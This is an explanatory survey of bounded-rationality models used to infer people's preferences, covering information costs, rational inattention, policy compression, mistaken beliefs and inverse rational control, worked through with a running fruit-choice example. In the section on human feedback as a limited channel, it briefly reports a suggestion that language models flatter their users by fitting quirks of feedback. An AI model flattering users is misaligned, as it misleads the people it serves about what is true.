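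A default policy can describe a learned habit as well as the position of the fruit. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a neural network learns the default by predicting the decision-maker's own deliberate policy, so the choices she often makes on reflection become automatic.

### Choosing without comparing every option

It is odd to model a person who thinks less as someone solving an optimisation problem with an added penalty, because the new problem is usually harder than the original. Solving it also takes effort, which calls for another penalty, and so on without end. This is close to the paradox that Savage feared. Ortega and colleagues avoid it with a search procedure that produces the right choice probabilities without the person calculating them.

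In this procedure, called rejection sampling, the person draws an option x from her default policy p₀ and looks up its utility, U(x). She accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − U\*]), where U\* is a target at least as high as the utility of the best option. If she rejects it, she draws again. The probability that she draws and accepts x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βU(x)), so her final choices follow the formula exactly.

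With Nina's 20/80 default, a β of 2 and a target of 1, she reaches into the bowl and keeps any orange she draws. If she draws an apple, she keeps it with probability e⁻², or 13.5 percent, and otherwise puts it back and reaches again. On any one reach, she keeps an orange with probability 0.2 and an apple with probability 0.108. Oranges therefore make up 65 percent of what she keeps, after 3.2 reaches on average, even though she never compares the two fruits.

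If Nina sets her target at 2 when the best fruit is worth 1, her choices stay the same but she needs about seven times as many reaches. If she sets it too low, she accepts anything above it without distinction, as Simon's house seller did, and the formula no longer holds.

Ortega and colleagues simulated this procedure with a million policies. They spaced a million points evenly between 0 and 1, squared them, and assigned the results to the policies at random as utilities. The default was uniform, and they ran 300 searches at each value of β. The number of policies inspected grew roughly in proportion to β, while the utility of the chosen policy rose more and more slowly. Under the acceptance rule, a search with these utilities at β = 10 inspects about 19 policies on average and chooses one with utility 0.89. At β = 100, it inspects about 199 and chooses one with utility 0.99. Finding the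 single best policy would require inspecting all million.

The effort depends on how the utilities are distributed and hardly at all on the number of options, so ten million policies with the same spread of utilities would take no longer. Splitting one option into several equivalent ones also changes nothing, provided that they divide its default probability among them. Suppose the commuter who likes the car and the bus equally has a default that gives half its probability to the car and a quarter to each of the two buses. She still takes a bus half the time. If the default instead gives each vehicle a third, she takes a bus two thirds of the time, and the earlier problem returns. The model can therefore handle duplicate options only if someone already knows which options the commuter regards as duplicates.

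Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, recommend reading the trade-off as an "as if" description, in which choices look to an outside observer like an optimal compromise, whatever process produced them. They add that one cannot tell from a single cost how a person should weigh time against memory or energy, because the cost depends only on where deliberation starts and ends.

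### Sequences of decisions

To extend the objective to a sequence, Ortega and Braun add up the rewards at every step and subtract an information cost at every step. The solution works backwards from the end. With the same β throughout and outcomes that are certain, it is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ p₀(a | s) exp(β[r(s, a) + V(s′)])

p(a | s) ∝ p₀(a | s) exp(β[r(s, a) + V(s′)])

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and V(s′) is the certainty equivalent of the decisions that remain from there. A later decision adds less value if making it well will take effort. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* presents a model of how the brain plans in which choices similarly fall between the best policy and a default, and a single parameter sets how strongly control is penalized.

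These equations are the soft values of maximum causal entropy IRL with a default policy added, and the addition can change the predictions. The driver in the earlier example has one route to the left and two to the right, all equally good. If her default policy gives each option equal probability at the first junction and at the fork, she turns right half the time, but if it gives the three complete routes equal probability, she turns right two thirds of the time. The difference between the single-action rule and the whole-trajectory rule can therefore be expressed as a difference in default policy.

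When chance affects the outcome, the theory allows a separate parameter, μ, for the environment. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, consider a problem in which the decision-maker acts and the world then responds. The earlier risky road, with its even chance of 0 or 4, is worth (1/μ) times the log of the average of exp(μ × reward). As μ approaches zero, this value approaches the ordinary expected reward, 2. At μ = 1 it is 3.3, as though the driver could partly choose her luck, and at μ = −1 it is 0.7, as though an opponent were choosing it for her. The 2008 approximation in which she gambled 79 percent of the time amounts to setting μ to 1.

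Negative values can help describe human choices. Offered a bet on the colour of a ball, most people prefer a box whose contents they can see to one with unknown proportions, and they still prefer it when the winning colour changes. No single set of beliefs about the hidden box explains this pattern, known as the Ellsberg paradox. Ortega and colleagues reproduce it by using a negative value to model the unknown proportions as though an adversary had picked them.

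### Friston's free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle uses the same term for something else. Friston's quantity is variational free energy, which comes from a method for approximating Bayesian inference. It measures the mismatch between a trial distribution q and a reference function φ:

F = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/φ(x))

In Bayesian inference, φ comes from a model of how hidden causes produce observations, and adjusting q to reduce F brings q closer to the correct posterior. Friston's theory extends this to action. It represents what an organism wants as a probability distribution over the sensations it should have, combines that distribution with the organism's model of the world to form φ, and describes both perception and action as ways of reducing F.

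If φ(x) is p₀(x) exp(βU(x)), then minimising F gives exactly the policy that Ortega and Braun derive. But in Ortega and Braun's theory, utility is separate from belief and the KL term penalises deliberation, whereas in Friston's, F measures error and preferences are part of the reference. Gottwald and Braun object that no first principle determines how to combine the desired sensations with the model of the world, and that researchers have done it in at least two ways. Ortega and Braun's version is useful for inferring a reward function because it keeps utility, the default and β separate.

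### Can the model fit anything?

That separation also leads to the main objection, which is that a researcher who can choose both β and the default policy after seeing the data can reproduce almost any choices. The crudest way is to set β to zero and declare that whatever the person did was her default. Nina's original record of eight apples and two oranges has the same probability under three different accounts. She may have no habit and a scaled preference of 1.39 for apples. She may be indifferent, with a habit of taking apples 80 percent of the time. Or she may have a scaled preference of 2 for oranges and a habit of taking apples 97 percent of the time. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that it optimises.

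Game theorists have had a similar argument about quantal response equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) recounts that Haile and colleagues proved the original version, which leaves the distribution of the random terms open, unfalsifiable in any static game. Later researchers restricted how choice probabilities may respond to pay-offs, and the restricted version excludes some behaviour. *S Equilibrium* (2023) raises the same worry about models whose parameters researchers pick after collecting the data, and mentions committing to a form in advance as one option.

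The information-cost model can be defended in a similar way, by measuring the default separately or by holding it and β fixed across tasks. In *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a study of navigation, the default is the policy that participants learned during a training phase, before the researchers tested them on shortcuts. The researchers therefore could not adjust the default to fit the test results.

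Holding the parameters fixed also separates explanations that fit the first task equally well. Suppose Nina chooses oranges 65 percent of the time. One researcher attributes this to a default of choosing oranges 20 percent of the time and a scaled preference of 2, and another to a 50 percent default and a scaled preference of 0.61. If the difference in utility between the fruits doubles, the first researcher predicts that she will choose oranges 93 percent of the time, and the second predicts 77 percent. A time limit can also test the explanations, because a person with less time to think should choose closer to her default.

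This reply is convincing only to the extent that β stays constant. Nina may think harder when more is at stake, and then an observer could not tell from her choices whether her utility had doubled or β had risen. Ortega and Braun suggest that changing the set of options might change both the default and β, and that shifts in β between contexts might help explain the Allais paradox, in which people reverse their preferences between gambles in a way that violates expected utility theory. Letting β and the default vary like this makes the model more realistic but harder to refute.

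The model is too strict about options to which the default gives zero probability. Choosing one even occasionally carries an infinite penalty, so no finite β can explain it. A driver whose default is to travel at exactly 50 could never travel at 51, which would be penalised as heavily as travelling at 90. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) gives examples of policies that look close to the default but have infinite KL divergence from it. It instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the actions are, so a small change of speed carries a small penalty.

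Researchers can also assume that the demonstrator's default is the one best suited to her range of tasks, so that they don't have to choose it themselves.

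## Limited attention and compressed policies

The best default policy for a range of situations is the person's own average behaviour across them. This result is part of the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003. The theory describes people who do not know what their options are worth and must decide how much to find out. Suppose that Nina's office has two kitchens, and each day someone leaves fruit in one of them. Going to the kitchen with the fruit is worth 1 to her, and going to the other is worth 0. She can ask colleagues first, but asking takes effort.

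### Paying for mutual information

Let the state s be the location of the fruit, let μ(s) be its probability, and let P(a | s) be the probability that Nina takes action a in that state. Her average behaviour is

P(a) = Σ μ(s) P(a | s)

Mutual information measures how strongly her actions depend on the state:

I = Σ μ(s) Σ P(a | s) ln(P(a | s)/P(a))

The mutual information I between the state and Nina's action is the KL divergence of her behaviour in each state from her average behaviour, averaged over the states. If she goes to the same kitchen every day, I is zero. If the fruit is equally likely to be in either of the two kitchens and she always finds it, I is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Nina maximises her expected reward minus λI, where λ is the penalty per nat and plays the role that 1/β had when the default was fixed.

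With any fixed default, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the demonstrator's average behaviour from that default. The second term is waste, and it is zero only when the default equals her average behaviour, so her average behaviour is the best default. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) takes the default as given for a single decision but derives it as part of the solution when there are many states.

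Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, offer a reason for measuring effort this way. If Nina learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, her total effort is proportional to the expected number of questions. She may ask about anything, so the theory does not need to assume what she notices. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) says the measure is popular largely because it is easy to work with.

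### Two equations and an algorithm

Matějka and McKay prove that the best policy satisfies

P(a | s) = P(a) exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b, s)/λ)

where u(a, s) is the reward for action a in state s. This is the familiar formula with P(a) as the default. But P(a) must also be the average of the P(a | s), so each equation needs the answer to the other. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) notes that only very special problems have a closed-form solution for the average.

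The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves the equations by alternating between them. It starts from a guess at the average behaviour, computes the choice probabilities in each state, averages those to get a new guess, and repeats. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, explain that the objective rises with every step, so the process converges. Each round multiplies the average probability of action a by

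Σ μ(s) exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b, s)/λ)

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. At the solution this factor is exactly 1 for every action Nina uses.

The two equations alone do not pick out the best policy. If Nina always goes upstairs, her average behaviour is to go upstairs, and both equations hold even if the fruit is nearly always downstairs. Caplin and colleagues add the missing condition that the factor must be at most 1 for every action she never uses, because she would gain by using any action whose factor was above 1.

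### A state too rare to check

Suppose each nat of information Nina uses reduces her reward by 0.5, and the two kitchens are equally likely. On average, she then chooses each kitchen half the time, and she goes to the correct one with probability e²/(1 + e²), or 88 percent. This uses about 0.33 nats, which reduces her reward by 0.16 and leaves a net reward of 0.72. Her net reward would be 0.65 if she always found the fruit and 0.50 if she guessed.

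Now suppose the fruit is upstairs on only one day in ten. Her average probability of going upstairs starts at 50 percent, drops to 20, 9, 6 and 4 percent in successive rounds of the algorithm, and keeps falling towards zero. At the solution she always goes downstairs and never asks. The factor for going upstairs is 0.86, so the missing condition holds.

The last column of the table shows the figure an observer would infer by applying the Boltzmann rule with the correct value, β = 2, and assuming that Nina knows where the fruit is. The true figure is 1 in every row.

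| Chance the fruit is upstairs | Right when it is downstairs | Right when it is upstairs | Information used (nats) | Inferred value of finding it upstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 88% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 96% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 98% | 47% | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 0 | −∞ |

In the first three rows, Nina asks just enough to be 88 percent sure of whichever kitchen she picks. In the last row she is 90 percent sure before asking anyone, so asking isn't worth the effort. She ignores an upstairs kitchen if its chance of having the fruit is below 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 percent.

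An observer who overlooks her limited attention sees her walk downstairs on days when the fruit is upstairs. If he assumes she is perfectly rational, he concludes that she does not care about fruit in the upstairs kitchen. If he uses the Boltzmann rule, he concludes that she prefers to miss it. *Attentional Complements* describes an economic version of this mistake, in which two goods that are substitutes in a person's utility look like complements in her purchases.

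The observer could find out by changing the stakes. If the fruit is worth 2 instead of 1, Nina wants to be 98 percent sure, and she starts asking even when the upstairs kitchen has the fruit only one day in ten. He could also put up a sign. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets λ depend on the setting, because clearly organised information takes less effort to use. If Nina then goes upstairs on the days the fruit is there, she wanted it all along.

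The test with higher stakes works only if the demonstrator can acquire more information. In Sims's 2003 version of the theory, a person's capacity to process information is fixed, however high the stakes. Matějka and McKay point out that the two versions give the same formula within one problem but can differ when the problem changes.

### Options that nobody considers

With more options, a rationally inattentive person often ignores most of them. Caplin and colleagues give an example with ten products, one good product worth 1 and nine worth nothing. The first product is the most likely to be the good one, at 22 percent, and each later product is four fifths as likely as the one before. At λ = 1, the buyer chooses only among the first three. She learns just enough that whichever of the three she buys has a 31 percent chance of being the good one. A learner who saw only her purchases might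 think she disliked the other seven.

An option can also drop out of the set she considers and then return as λ falls and information becomes easier to acquire. In another of their examples, a buyer with fixed tastes can take a safe product worth 5.5 or one of five risky products, each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. She always takes the safe one at λ = 30, sometimes takes it at λ = 20, and never takes it at λ = 2. At λ = 1 she sometimes takes it again, because she now learns enough to recognise the rare occasions when all five risky products are worth 0.

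This approach also solves the problem of the duplicate buses. A commuter who knows in advance that two buses are equally good treats them as one option, and Matějka and McKay prove that adding the second doesn't change her probability of driving. The default is her average behaviour, so it adjusts automatically. When nothing distinguishes the options in advance, that average is uniform and the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule.

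Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular. Suppose someone can take a sure 0.5 or an option that pays 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise. If the state is unlikely enough, she takes the sure 0.5 without investigating. Now add a third option that pays a large sum in the likely state and loses the same amount in the unlikely one. She now has good reason to find out which state she is in before choosing, and if she learns that it is the unlikely one, her best choice is the option that pays 1. In a random utility model, adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one, so a learner who uses such a model cannot fit this behaviour at any β.

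### Compressed policies in learned behaviour

The psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman apply the same trade-off to habits that people learn by trial and error. They call the mutual information between states and actions "policy complexity". Limiting it simplifies the policy, which they call "policy compression". They use the formula above, with learned Q-values as the rewards. It predicts perseveration, a tendency to repeat the same actions whatever the situation, because it makes actions that are common overall more likely even in states where they are wrong.

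In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested this on 200 online participants using three tasks, each with a control block and a block designed to encourage compression. In each block, participants saw one of three images at a time and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys to press for each image. They normally had two seconds to respond.

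In the first task, one image appeared in 90 of 150 trials and each of the other two in 30. The correct key for the common image was wrong for the rarer images, where it was no better or worse than the other wrong key. When people made mistakes on the rarer images, they still favoured the common image's key. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rarer images. Average reward was higher than in the control block, while policy complexity was about the same.

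In the second task, one key was correct for all three images, and two of the images also had another key that was just as good. People preferred the shared key for both of those images, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. They also used a simpler policy than in the control block and earned more. The preference is the more informative result because neither key was a mistake. A standard reinforcement learning model and one that adds working memory both predict that people will use the two keys equally often. A learner who explained these choices by reward alone would wrongly conclude that people enjoyed pressing the shared key.

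The third task cut the time limit to one second. The same key was correct for two images, and time pressure increased how often people wrongly pressed it for the third image by 0.32 standard deviations. Mistakes with a less common key did not increase. Complexity and reward both fell by about half a standard deviation. The model predicts this pattern if people with less time stay closer to their default.

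People with simpler policies relied more on the common key. In the second task, the correlation between policy complexity and this bias was −0.82, although Lai and Gershman calculated both from the same choices, so some correlation was likely. Among people with simple policies, those with more bias gained more reward relative to the control block. Each person's policy complexity was moderately stable, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57 between tasks. This stability could reflect a fixed capacity or how much effort each person chose to make, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish the two.

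Each level of complexity has a highest achievable average reward, and together these form a frontier. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice, describes points above the frontier as unachievable and points below it as suboptimal. In Nina's case, when the two kitchens are equally likely, she can be right 88 percent of the time using 0.33 nats. If she always went downstairs when the fruit was downstairs, but went upstairs on only 68 percent of the days when it was upstairs, she would use the same amount of information and be right only 84 percent of the time.

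Most participants fell short of the frontier. Lai and Gershman take this as evidence of errors that compression does not explain, possibly including motor habits and a tendency to repeat recent actions. They also found several versions of their model fitted almost equally well. Policy compression explains a bias in people's choices, but a learner that assumed everyone was on the frontier would have to attribute the remaining errors to something else, such as people's rewards.

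### Testing for costly attention without a formula

These models assume that mutual information measures effort, which is clearly wrong in some ways. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so by this measure, telling 49 red balls from 51 takes no more effort than telling 10 from 90. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, trace the measure to the property that splitting a state into two with the same rewards does not change behaviour. They list several ways people depart from the model, including context effects and a weak response to incentives.

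The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found a way to test for costly attention without choosing a measure of its cost. The researcher needs to know the true state on each occasion and how often the person takes each action in each state, but not what the person saw or thought. The person must face at least two settings with different rewards but the same prior probabilities and attention costs.

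The test has two conditions. The first, "no improving action switches", requires that people use what they have learned. Nina fails it if the fruit was upstairs on only 40 percent of the days when she went there, because she should have gone downstairs on those days instead.

The second, "no improving attention cycles", checks that people pay attention where it matters most. Suppose the kitchens are equally likely and Nina finds the fruit 88 percent of the time when it is worth 1, but only 80 percent when it is worth 2. Her total over one day of each kind is 0.88 + 1.60 = 2.48. If she had swapped her levels of attention, the total would have been 0.80 + 1.76 = 2.56 for the same effort, so no cost of attention can make her behaviour optimal. In Caplin and Dean's experiments, people's behaviour was broadly consistent with costly attention, and the results clearly rejected theories in which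 learning does not respond to incentives.

The same conditions can be used to infer rewards and attention costs from behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes them as linear inequalities whose unknowns are the rewards and the cost of attention in each setting. If the inequalities have no solution, the person was not rationally inattentive. If they have solutions, each explains the data equally well, so the method gives a set of possible rewards and costs. Nina's two kitchens and two levels of reward give ten unknowns and six inequalities.

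If the rewards are known, the inequalities put bounds on the costs of attention. Suppose Nina is right 88 percent of the time when the fruit is worth 1 and 98 percent when it is worth 2. At the lower reward, the extra attention would have gained her 0.10 and she chose not to give it, so its cost is at least 0.10. At the higher reward, it gained her 0.20 and she did give it, so its cost is at most 0.20. The mutual-information formula with λ = 0.5 puts the cost at 0.14, but any other formula that stays within these bounds would also pass the test.

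When neither the rewards nor the costs are known, the test can be too easy to pass, because a person who is indifferent to everything and has zero attention costs satisfies every inequality, whatever she does. Krishnamurthy excludes this solution by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin, but a set of possible answers remains. The second condition compares settings, so it needs at least two. The mathematics also assumes unlimited observations, so that the recorded frequencies equal the true probabilities.

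### Human feedback as a limited channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models people who give feedback to AI systems as having limited capacity. In this model, what a person wants first becomes an internal judgement and then a visible signal, such as a rating. Each stage can carry a limited amount of information, and the smaller of the two capacities, C, limits how much the signal can reveal about what the person wants.

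Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information, to prove a floor on the learner's error. If the person's target is equally likely to be any of M possibilities and each requires a different response, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M

With 1,000 possible targets and feedback that carries 2 nats of information, the learner must be wrong at least 61 percent of the time. The formula does not include the number of training examples, and Cao concludes that more labels cannot push the error below this floor while the capacity and the number of targets stay fixed.

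That conclusion depends on the model's setup, in which each message concerns a freshly drawn target and the learner must respond after seeing only that message and its context. More examples can teach the learner how to interpret messages, but they cannot add information to the current message. When the learner is instead inferring a stable reward function, every answer concerns the same target, so ten clear yes-or-no answers to well-chosen questions can single out one target among 1,024, even though each answer carries at most 0.69 nats.

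Cao also suggests that once a learner has extracted all the useful information, further training fits quirks of the feedback, and that this may help explain why language models flatter their users. The theorem does not establish this. It takes the capacities as given, and Cao lists measuring them as future work.

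## Inferring mistaken beliefs and information limits

A rationally inattentive person may know very little, but her beliefs are right on average. People also hold false beliefs, and acting sensibly on one looks like having a strange preference. Suppose the upstairs kitchen normally has apples and the downstairs kitchen has oranges, but the caterers swapped them overnight. Nina wants an apple and hasn't heard about the swap, so she goes upstairs, where the oranges now are. A colleague who assumes she knows about the swap concludes that she wants an orange.

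A behaviour model can allow for this by computing expected utility from the demonstrator's beliefs instead of from the facts. If Nina gives probability q to the apples being upstairs, and values an apple Δ more than an orange, then going upstairs is worth (2q − 1)Δ more to her than going downstairs. Under the Boltzmann rule,

log odds of going upstairs = β(2q − 1)Δ

If β is 2, Δ is 1 and q is 0.9, the chance that she goes upstairs is 83 percent. A colleague who knew that figure but thought she had heard about the swap would set q to 0 and infer a Δ of −0.8, a clear preference for oranges.

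Her choices determine only the product of β, the belief term and the preference, so separating them requires other evidence. The colleague could ask her to fetch an orange for him. If she sets off downstairs, she evidently thinks the oranges are there, so her own trip upstairs was for an apple.

### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman model a demonstrator who can be wrong about the world and can give in to temptation. She assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, using expected utilities calculated from these probabilities.

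The temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. Economists call her "naive" if she doesn't foresee such reversals and "sophisticated" if she does.

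In the main example, Alice and Beth can each eat at a vegetarian café or at one of two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the farther branch, and stops there for a donut. Her path is odd whichever food she prefers, since someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch.

Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her and the café 14, and k is 1 per minute. The nearer branch is 3 minutes away, the further one 4 and the café 6. At the start, the café counts for 14/7, or 2, and the nearest donut for 6/4, or 1.5, so she heads for the café. Outside the further branch, a donut counts for 6 and the café, now two minutes away, for 14/3, or about 4.7, so she buys a donut. Beth has the same tastes but foresees this, so she takes an 8-minute route that avoids the donuts.

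If Alice is naive and the other numbers are right, her path implies that the café is worth between 10.5 and 18 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the further one. The other explanation for her path is that she is not naive but her choices are very noisy.

Evans and colleagues start from uniform priors and compute a joint posterior over a person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, and whether the person is naive. The posterior often contains several explanations. If a nearby noodle shop is closed, for example, Beth may have made her detour because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The learner infers a high utility for noodles only to the extent that this mistake is probable, because if Beth knew the shop was closed, her route is no evidence about her taste for noodles.

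In another example, a person eats donuts twice and at the café once. A learner that models temptation assigns a probability of only 0.59 to her preferring the café, or a higher one if its prior makes very noisy behaviour unlikely. A learner that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers donuts.

Evans and colleagues also showed Alice's or Beth's path to 120 people, who had already seen the same person go directly to the café twice and knew that she had accurate information. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. This shows that the model's inferences about familiar situations are much like people's, but not that either the model or the participants would be right about a real person's preferences.

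### Wrong ideas about what actions do

People can be wrong about the consequences of their actions. A driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for a dry road. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs by watching people pursue assigned goals, using the known rewards to work out how people think their actions affect the world. The researchers then hold this internal model fixed and infer unknown goals.

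This method assumes people follow the soft version of the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values that depend on their internal model of what will happen next. The learner fits separate Q-values for each task to make the observed actions probable, along with one internal model shared by all the tasks. The fitting objective penalizes any difference between these Q-values and those implied by the known rewards and the internal model.

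One task is usually not enough to infer what a person believes. When Nina goes downstairs to fetch an orange, she may think that both kitchens have oranges. A learner can explain behaviour on a single task by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Further tasks with different goals rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that people expect only outcomes that some action could really produce. This helps when people's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

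In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of users with wrong internal models, while the two-stage method learned them accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together, with no rewards known in advance, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to a general proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and her departures from rationality.

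They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the internal model that best explained their actions was a slower version of the game. A program used this model to infer where each player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

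The improvement is only indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, because the assistance slowed the craft by about 30 percent, which could make landing easier whatever the player believed. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but lack the capacity to plan with them, in which case the inferred model describes a simplification rather than a mistaken belief. The internal models in their continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues expect that larger models would need stronger assumptions.

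### Acting on what one can see

An agent may also act to gather information. In one robotics task, an agent must reach a target in a dark room with a light some distance away. The agent can judge its position only near the light, so it goes there first and then returns to the target. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 such paths by an agent that had no preference for the light. A learner based on maximum causal entropy, which did not model what the agent could see, inferred that the agent liked being in the lit part of the room. A learner that also inferred the agent's perceptual uncertainty correctly estimated this preference to be close to zero.

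Inverse rational control applies this idea to animals. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) describes animals as "rational but not optimal", meaning that each acts as well as it can according to its own, possibly flawed, model of the world. The method distinguishes the true parameters of the task, which the experimenter knows because she designed it, from the animal's internal parameters, θ, which the learner has to infer. These internal parameters cover the animal's subjective rewards and costs and its assumptions about its own movements and senses.

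In the test task, called "catching fireflies", a target flashes on the ground of a virtual world and disappears. The animal steers towards where the target was and earns a reward for stopping close enough. There are no landmarks, so the animal has to estimate its position from the way the ground texture streams past, and its estimate becomes less certain as it moves.

The experimenter can record the animal's true position and its steering, but not its noisy impressions of the scene. The learner therefore generates many sequences of impressions that the animal might have had, and works out the belief each would have produced. It then looks for the θ that maximises the average over these sequences of

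Σ [ln P(oₜ | sₜ, θ) + ln P(aₜ | bₜ, θ)]

where sₜ is the true state at time t, oₜ the animal's impression of it, bₜ its belief and aₜ its action. The learner then generates new sequences with the improved θ and repeats the process. To avoid solving a new planning problem for every candidate, Kwon and colleagues first train one neural network to act well under the whole range of possible internal models. In simulations with 500 fireflies, the inferred parameters closely matched the true ones.

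Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reports the first fit to real animals. The fitted model reproduced the monkeys' behaviour. Its parameters suggest that monkeys change how much they rely on their senses when the joystick behaves unexpectedly, and that they value targets straight ahead more than targets to the side. A learner that assumed the monkeys valued only the official reward would have had to treat that preference as error.

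For real monkeys, there is no true θ to compare the estimate with, but brain recordings offer some independent evidence. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* reports on three monkeys that performed a similar task. The researchers used the activity of groups of neurons to decode task states that the monkeys could not see, and the decoded states predicted the monkeys' errors on individual trials. This supports the assumption that monkeys track the hidden target internally, but it does not confirm any particular fitted parameter.

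In *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024) fitted the same kind of model to 14 autistic people and 25 others. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths. No single parameter differed much between the groups, but the parameters together separated them better. Participants' beliefs about how strongly the joystick would turn them contributed most to the separation. With so many parameters and only 39 people, part of the separation could be due to chance, so the result needs testing on new participants.

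### Three costs of processing information

Inverse rational control allows for a wrong model of the world without explaining why someone has it. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes inverse bounded rational control, which treats biased beliefs and imperfect choices as results of a trade-off between reward and information costs. The main example is a doctor who repeatedly decides whether to run another test or make a diagnosis. A recognition policy turns test results into beliefs about the patient, a decision policy turns those beliefs into actions, and either policy can depart from the ideal.

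The doctor maximises her expected discounted reward minus three costs, each of which is a weight times an average KL divergence.

The decision cost measures how far her actions depart from a default policy, such as standard clinical guidelines. This is the cost of deliberation in the earlier information-theoretic models.

The specification cost measures how far the model of the world she uses at a given moment departs from her unbiased knowledge. For example, she may be unsure how accurate a test is and favor a high estimate when she is about to use it.

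The recognition cost measures how far her updated beliefs depart from a default distribution over beliefs. It penalises surprising changes of mind.

Jarrett and colleagues interpret the reciprocals of the three weights as flexibility, optimism and adaptivity. Flexibility is their name for the rationality parameter. They use β for a different quantity, the weight on the specification cost.

The solution for actions is the familiar one, and the solution for models of the world has the same form:

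P(model | belief, action) ∝ neutral(model) × exp(optimism × value of the action if the model is true)

The doctor therefore gives extra weight to models under which her action would turn out well. Suppose a test is equally likely to be 60 or 80 percent accurate, and running it is worth 1 more if the higher figure is right. With an optimism of 0.8, she gives the higher figure a probability of 69 percent instead of 50. With zero optimism her beliefs are unbiased, and with negative optimism she gives extra weight to models under which her action would turn out badly.

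### What the learner fixes and what it infers

The researcher has to choose which parts of this model the learner may adjust. Ordinary IRL infers the reward function and assumes that the rest is ideal. In their experiments, Jarrett and colleagues instead specify the reward, the discount factor, the unbiased knowledge and the defaults, and infer the three weights. This shows how the doctor falls short of a stated goal rather than what she wants. Their framework would also allow a learner to infer the reward, but the results would be more ambiguous.

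For each candidate set of weights, the learner solves for the two policies, then runs the recognition policy through the recorded test results to reconstruct the doctor's belief bₜ before each action aₜ. The log-likelihood of the record, apart from a constant, is

Σ log P(aₜ | bₜ)

The doctor's belief at each step depends only on results and actions up to that point, so she never acts on a test result she has not yet seen. The sum is simpler than the one for fireflies because the learner sees the same test results as the doctor. For any given weights, she could have only one belief, so the learner does not need to average over hidden impressions. A random search like Ramachandran and Amir's then gives a posterior over the weights.

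### Two doctors who stop too early

Jarrett and colleagues simulated one doctor who was too optimistic and another who was not adaptive enough. Their patients were equally likely to be ill or healthy, and each test was 70 percent accurate. A doctor lost 1 point for each test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for an incorrect one. Both doctors tended to diagnose illness after two positive tests, when an unbiased and adaptive doctor would have waited for a third.

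Their reasons differ. Two positive results from a test that is 70 percent accurate raise the probability of illness from 50 to 84 percent, and a third raises it to 93 percent. A doctor who thinks the test is 80 percent accurate reaches 94 percent after two results and stops because she overrates the evidence. The doctor with low adaptivity interprets the evidence correctly but needs less of it before she stops.

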